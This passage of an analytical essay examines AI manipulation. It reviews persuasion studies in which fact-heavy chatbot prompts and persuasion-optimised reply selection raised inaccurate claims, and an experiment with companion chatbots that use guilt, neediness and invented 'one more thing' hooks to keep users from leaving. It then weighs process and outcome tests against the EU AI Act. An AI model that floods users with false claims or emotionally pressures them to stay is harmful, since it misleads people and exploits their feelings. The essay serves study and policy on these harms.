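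In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the listener's experiences before arguing (deep canvassing). The prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

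The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a shift in opinion about 0.3 points larger. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. As with DeepMind's cues, the researchers randomised the prompts and not the claims, so something else about the prompts that produced more claims could have contributed.

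This study also helps explain why Gemini did better than the cards. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote. Some of a chatbot's advantage over cards probably comes from letting people ask questions and get answers, which is hardly manipulation.

### What happened to accuracy

A language model with web search checked more than 466,000 of the claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive models were less accurate with the information prompt, which was the most persuasive prompt. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that prompt and 78% with the others. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

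The number of false claims rose even more than the percentage did, because the same version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the others. A typical conversation with the information prompt would therefore contain about sixteen accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, compared with at most eight accurate and two inaccurate with the other prompts.

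Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar when they selected replies purely for their effect. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, had a chatbot write at least twelve candidates, and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody had told the system to say anything false.

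The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when given the ordinary information prompt. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product of producing so many claims. But the evidence from Llama is thin, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made many more false claims might have persuaded more people, or fewer if they had noticed.

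### Why false facts are hard to put on a list

Suppose a chatbot argues for a housing policy by calmly giving six statistics, two of them wrong. It has used none of DeepMind's eight cues, such as frightening people, blaming someone or inventing a deadline. A judge looking for those cues would pass the reply, although the chatbot might change more minds this way than by making people feel guilty.

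An auditor could add false claims to the list and have a model with web search check them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But a misremembered figure, like the railway clerk's wrong train time, isn't manipulative, so she would still have to separate errors from manipulation.

A limit on the share of false claims would also not restrict their number. Under a 20% limit, a chatbot that made 25 claims could mislead a user five times and pass, while one that made four claims and got one wrong would fail. Limiting the number of false claims per conversation would handle these cases better, though it would also favour chatbots that say very little.

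The true claims are a problem too. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 25 claims amount to one every 22 seconds, which leaves a user almost no time to check or even think about any of them. She may reasonably conclude that a position with so much evidence behind it is probably right. Whether the chatbot has overwhelmed her reasoning or informed her depends on how she uses the claims, which the reply doesn't show.

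To test whether a flood of facts persuades people through its content or its volume, a developer could tell them afterwards which claims were false and ask for their opinion again. Someone who changed her mind because of three statistics should usually become less confident when she learns that two of them were wrong. If corrections make no difference to most people, the volume of claims probably persuaded them more than the content did. That would be a better reason to count a flood of facts as a manipulative technique than its effectiveness.

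### When a companion doesn't want the user to leave

The correlations in the DeepMind study would be easier to interpret if the researchers had randomly assigned the cues to participants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this with the messages that companion chatbots send when a user says goodbye. They first counted the manipulative tactics in commercial apps and then tested five of them on people.

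To count manipulative replies, the researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot before saying it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app and labelled the replies themselves. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness companion, never used any.

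In the experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie. They then sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. After that, they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average messages sent |
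|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says she needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hints at something still to tell | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so this is much stronger evidence than the correlations in the policy trials that particular techniques affect people.

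The comparison may still overstate the effect of manipulation. The polite goodbye wished people a peaceful day and gave them no reason to answer, while the other replies invited a response. A harmless question, such as whether they wanted a summary of the conversation, might also have kept people another half a minute. Using such a question as a second control would show how much of the delay came from the emotional pressure.

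### A longer stay isn't always a larger influence

People also spent the extra time differently depending on the reply. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and some were angry. Of those whose arm Jessie had "grabbed", about a third objected, and one asked whether she was threatening them.

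A statistical analysis of people's reported feelings showed a similar pattern. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at something more to say. Anger was associated with sending more messages and words, but not with staying longer. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. The measure of engagement therefore went up when users complained. An auditor who counted only messages would record a success for the tactic when a user wrote "you can't stop me" and left, even though she had resisted the chatbot.

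The lack of an effect through guilt fits the DeepMind team's finding that appeals to guilt were associated with less change in belief. But guilt may still be harmful. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A user who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may respond very differently when it says it needs her.

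The most effective reply was also the least obviously manipulative. Jessie only said that she wanted to tell the user one more thing, as friends often do. Saying this as the user leaves is helpful if the chatbot has remembered that she meant to call her mother, but it is a trick if the chatbot has nothing to say and will invent something once she stays. A judge would have to read the next few messages to tell which it was.

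In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the manipulative replies could also make people more likely to feel manipulated, want to stop using the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive language had the worst effects. This gives a company a commercial reason to remove the replies that sound worst but keep those hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. Doing so would lower its rate of obvious manipulation without necessarily letting people leave any sooner.

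### Weighting the count

Counting manipulative techniques can rank products in the wrong order, even when every technique has an effect. Suppose one companion app responds to half of all farewells by suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, and a second responds to a fifth of them by hinting that it has something more to tell the user. Both otherwise say a polite goodbye. The first app uses a manipulative technique two and a half times as often, but if the effects in Jessie's experiment carried over, it would delay users by about 14 seconds on average, and the second app would delay them by about 16.

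An auditor could correct for this by weighting each technique by its measured effect. She would need separate weights for different products, since results differed greatly between finance and health in the DeepMind trials, and a technique's effect on someone leaving a chat may be a poor guide to its effect on someone choosing a pension. She would also have to remeasure the weights as users got to know the chatbot.

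The weights would also depend on which effect she measured. If she used changes in political opinion, the experiments with 707 issues suggest that giving people checkable facts would get one of the largest weights. Her score would then penalise a chatbot for offering accurate evidence. She could avoid this by measuring how often each technique leads people to options classed as harmful, because true and relevant facts should then usually lower a chatbot's score.

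## Where do the two tests disagree, and can one standard use both?

A score that weights manipulative techniques by how often they lead people to harmful options already combines the two tests. Simpler combinations are possible, such as forbidding whatever fails either test, and each combination misclassifies different cases. Applying the tests separately to the same cases first makes the combinations easier to compare.

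### Eight cases

The verdicts depend on the version of each test. These are the versions used here:

- *Process test:* a reply fails if it gives the user a false or misleading belief, provokes a feeling out of proportion to checkable facts, or puts pressure on a user who has refused. This joins the trickery and pressure accounts with "or", and it requires no intent. An LLM judge reads the whole conversation but knows nothing else about the products in it.
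- *Harm version:* an influence fails if, six months later, it has left the user with noticeably less money or worse health than a plain, accurate answer would have.
- *Endorsement version:* an influence fails if the user, after six months and a full explanation of how the assistant worked, disapproves of how it changed what she did or wanted. The question concerns the change and not the method.

| Case | What happens | Process test | Harm version | Endorsement version |
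|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung photograph | An assistant shows a smoker a diseased lung and states the risk accurately. He smokes less and is glad. | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Shaming | A health assistant tells a user to be ashamed of one salty meal. She eats better than she would have after plain advice, and likes her new diet. | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Nagging | A shop's assistant asks again after each of five refusals. The user buys headphones that are good and fairly priced, but wishes she hadn't. | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
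| Failed guilt trip | A companion chatbot says it will be heartbroken if the user cancels. She cancels. | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Exercise plan | An assistant recommends a sensible plan to a man with an undiagnosed heart defect. He ends up in hospital and wishes he had never started. | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Vacuum cleaner | A shop's assistant gives six true points in favour of a $200 model and doesn't mention that most of them break within months. The user's breaks. | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
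| Encouragement | An assistant warmly congratulates a user on four days without a cigarette. He holds out. | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Lost friends | A companion chatbot turns cold whenever the user mentions her friends. She drops them and sleeps badly, but says she prefers life this way. | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

Most people would probably call five of these cases manipulation: the shaming, the nagging, the guilt trip, the vacuum cleaner and the lost friends. Compared with those judgments, the process test gets one case wrong and each version of the outcome test gets four.

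The yardstick favours the process test, though, because "manipulation" mostly refers to a way of influencing people. If the tests were judged instead on identifying which conversations left users worse off, the harm version would be right every time by definition. Other process tests would also do worse. A strict ban on non-rational influence would forbid the lung photograph and the encouragement. The hidden-influence version would allow the shaming, the nagging and the guilt trip, because the user can see all three happening.

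### Why the verdicts differ

The shaming fails the process test because one salty meal doesn't justify that much shame. The outcome versions allow it because the user is healthier and pleased with her diet.

The two outcome versions give different results for the nagging because one uses an observer's judgment and the other uses the user's. An observer sees good headphones at a fair price and finds no loss. But the user had decided to keep her money for something else, and she still thinks that was the right decision.

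The failed guilt trip changed nothing, so there is no result for either outcome version to condemn, unless the developer judges expected harm instead.

The exercise plan was supported by good reasons but had a terrible result, so the process test allows it and both versions of the outcome test forbid it.

The disagreement about the vacuum cleaner has a more practical cause. The judge passes the reply only because it has no data on how often the machine breaks. If the auditor gave the judge the shop's return records, the judge would rate the reply as misleading and all the verdicts would match.

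The user who lost her friends approves of the change because the chatbot taught her to value its company over theirs. If the auditor disqualified her approval because of how the chatbot produced it, the endorsement version would forbid the influence too.

### Three ways to combine them

Suppose the developer combines the process test with the harm version.

| Rule | Forbids | Wrongly allows | Wrongly forbids |
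|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid only if both tests fail | Lost friends | Shaming, nagging, guilt trip, vacuum cleaner | Nothing |
| Forbid if either test fails | Shaming, nagging, guilt trip, exercise plan, vacuum cleaner, lost friends | Nothing | Exercise plan |
| Process test before release, outcomes afterwards | Shaming, nagging, guilt trip and lost friends before release; vacuum cleaner later | Vacuum cleaner, until buyers complain | Nothing, if someone investigates each bad result |

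A rule that forbids influence only when it fails both tests protects innocent influence, because it still allows honest advice that turns out badly and harmless messages that an overcautious judge flags. But it also allows nearly all the manipulation. Replacing the harm version with the endorsement version doesn't help, since the rule would then forbid only the nagging.

A standard that forbids whatever fails either test catches all five manipulative cases, including the vacuum cleaner case that the process test missed. But the developer would then have to treat the exercise plan as manipulation. An assistant trained under this standard might learn to avoid giving health advice, because any advice will sometimes end badly.

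Eight chosen cases can't show how large these effects are, but some invented numbers give an idea. Take the earlier audit of 10,000 replies, in which 200 were manipulative and the judge flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Add an outcome check that flags 40% of the manipulative replies, since much manipulation does no measurable harm, and 3% of the innocent ones, through bad luck. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the totals are:

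| Rule | Manipulative replies missed (of 200) | Innocent replies forbidden (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Process test alone | 20 | 490 |
| Outcome check alone | 120 | 294 |
| Both must fail | 128 | 15 |
| Either is enough | 12 | 769 |
| Process first, then investigate bad outcomes | 12 | 490 |

Forbidding a reply only when both tests flag it cuts the number of wrongly forbidden replies from 490 to 15, but misses more manipulation than either test alone. Forbidding a reply when either test flags it catches eight more manipulative replies than the process test alone, but also forbids 279 more innocent ones.

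The sequence in the last row avoids that drawback only if people treat bad outcomes as a reason to re-examine the assistant's replies. If a bad outcome led automatically to a ban, the sequence would be the "either" rule applied later. Suppose that, after release, people complain about both the vacuum cleaner reply and the exercise plan. An investigator compares the first reply with the shop's records and finds that the assistant left out the fact a buyer most needed. She finds nothing misleading in the second, though she may suggest that the assistant ask about heart trouble.

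The investigations take a lot of work. In the example, someone has to examine 287 replies to find eight manipulative ones, and she may misjudge some of them. The sequence also leaves the first buyers with broken vacuum cleaners. And it will never catch an assistant that promotes a decent product with selective claims, because the judge sees only true statements and nobody complains.

A developer also has to decide whether good outcomes can lift a ban. The maker of the health assistant might show that users' diets improved over six months and ask to use shaming again. If the standard allowed that, it would gradually come to forbid only what fails both tests.

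### The European ban as a "both" rule

The best-known legal rule on AI manipulation is a rule of the "both" kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, in the text of February 2025, divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
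2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

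The technique requirement is a process test, and so is most of the distortion requirement, because it concerns how well someone can decide. The last condition is a harm-based outcome test with a high threshold. No part of the clause depends on whether people approve of how the system changed them.

The clause's wording on manipulation was still unchanged in autumn 2026, although the European Union had amended other parts of Article 5. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

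Of the eight cases, the lost friends case is the most likely to meet all four conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. Bad sleep alone might not count as significant harm. The nagging and guilt trip cases almost certainly fall outside the ban, since neither buying fairly priced headphones nor cancelling a subscription causes significant harm. The Commission accepts that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so the vacuum cleaner case might involve a deceptive technique, but a $200 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm. Using six similarly selective points to recommend a bad pension could cause significant harm.

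The shaming is harder to classify. This user's diet improved, but the Act prohibits a practice involving a system, not a single reply. If the assistant shames a million people, some of them will have eating disorders, and significant harm may be reasonably likely even though most users benefit. The Commission reasons this way about a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban covers such a chatbot if its provider took no proper precautions, even if the provider did not intend the result. Someone who followed the sensible exercise plan might also end up in hospital with heart trouble, but only the chatbot used a manipulative technique.

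### How the guidelines handle intent, awareness and harm

The Commission's guidelines answer several questions on which philosophers disagree. They don't require any human to intend the manipulation, and they accept that a system may learn it in training. But they exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate measures against likely harm. Two companies with identical chatbots could therefore get different verdicts, which is normal for a rule about who should be fined, though it would seem odd in a definition of manipulation.

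The ban can also cover a technique that people notice but can't control or resist, so a label on the companion chatbot wouldn't automatically make it legal. To judge whether a technique impairs decisions, authorities are to consider the average member of the group it targets, though they may consider a specific individual instead if the manipulation is highly personalised. They don't have to show that the distortion has already happened.

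The Commission suggests judging whether harm is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises don't normally qualify. Scale has a limited role, because the effects on each individual must be material. On that reading, a chatbot that steered five million subscribers into paying 40 cents too much each month would fall outside the ban.

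The Commission uses different halves of the rule to excuse similar techniques in two of its examples. It says a system that teaches languages with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if the system is transparent and users freely consent, which is an argument about process. For a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, the Commission doesn't mention consent and argues from the result, saying the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal messages could reasonably complain, and the complaint would succeed under the process test.

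The penalty partly explains why lawmakers would accept a rule that misses so much. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly. When a company could be fined that much by mistake, it makes sense to tolerate missing more real violations.

Other laws cover some of what the Article 5 ban misses. European consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to affect the average consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. This could cover the nagging and the vacuum cleaner. The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using interfaces that mislead or coerce people. European law as a whole reserves the heaviest fines for influence that fails both tests and uses rules closer to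 a process test for ordinary commerce. A developer who borrowed only the wording of Article 5 would leave out those rules.

The clause still doesn't fully cover changes in what people want. Franklin and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft for protecting behaviour but not preferences, warning that a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The Commission partly closes the gap by counting damage to how people form opinions and beliefs, and by saying that the timing of the harm doesn't matter if it is reasonably likely. But an app that led Nina to prefer scrolling to reading, without harming her finances, sleep or health, would stay legal under this clause, even if the prospect of that change would have appalled her beforehand.

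### Is the ban really about outcomes?

Akbulut and colleagues read both the AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice as defining harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". For the Act, they cite the condition of significant harm.

The Act uses harm to determine which manipulation it prohibits, not what counts as manipulation. The exercise plan put a man in hospital, but it doesn't violate Article 5(1)(a) because the assistant used no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission says the article's primary focus is "on the nature of the techniques". It also describes simulated phishing attacks, which teach employees to recognise fraud, as using manipulative and deceptive techniques, although they fall outside the ban.

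The reading fits the neighbouring clause, Article 5(1)(b), somewhat better. That clause protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require the system to impair their ability to make an informed decision, so whether it applies depends more on the harm. But the system must still exploit the vulnerability, so a bad result for a vulnerable person isn't enough.

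DeepMind's researchers are also right in a practical sense. Once an authority has found that a system is plainly manipulative, the case depends on whether the system causes harm. A company briefing its lawyers on the quit-smoking chatbot would focus mostly on showing that users benefit.

The researchers recorded effects well below the legal threshold, partly because many small harms can add up to a large one for society. The Commission insists on material effects for each individual, which leaves out this cumulative harm.

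### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between five and 15 of them. The chapter covers models rather than finished products, so it wouldn't apply to a small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model, although the model's provider should consider foreseeable uses.

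According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that these providers must always assess. The other three are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition of the manipulation risk as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it can occur through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

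The Code's definition covers a broader range of means than Article 5 but a narrower range of targets. It lists persuasion alongside deception, so it relies on the word "distortion" to separate a misleading campaign from an honest one, but the phrase "strategic distortion" gives no way to tell them apart. Shaming a single dieter would not count, because the target is far too small. A model that could shift the views of millions of voters would be a concern even before anyone used it that way, because the Code deals with what a model enables.

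The Code considers outcomes in terms of risk. Its preamble says that in doubtful cases, readers should interpret its list of risks according to the probability and severity of harm. DeepMind's description is therefore more accurate for the Code than for Article 5, although the Code concerns expected harm to society, not measured loss to a user.

The Code's timing resembles the sequence of a check before release and a check on outcomes afterwards. Before putting a model on the market, a provider has to identify each risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and start again. It must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life and keep monitoring after release. Serious incidents and monitoring results can lead to a deeper or entirely new assessment, which is the same investigative use of outcomes that spared the exercise plan. Unlike that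 sequence, the Code doesn't limit the check before release to process, so a provider could count manipulative cues, run persuasion trials with volunteers, or do both.

Providers still have to work out which situations to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code met for the third time and discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios. Providers would need trials on political opinions for a scenario about election advertising, but a scenario about a minister's AI adviser would require a few experts, who are hard to recruit through crowd-working platforms.

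### What developers have written

The developers' documents differ as much as the laws do. OpenAI's Model Spec relies mainly on a process test. Its 2025 text tells the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and gives psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains wording of all three kinds. It has clauses on rational agency and on users' interests, and it judges whether reliance on Claude is acceptable partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, is closest to an outcome test. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes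 settings, and severe additional harm could reasonably be expected to result. The threshold doesn't specify a technique beyond "manipulative capabilities", so evaluators who measured only changes in belief could count a model as reaching it even if the model persuaded people with accurate facts, which the company's own researchers would call rational persuasion.
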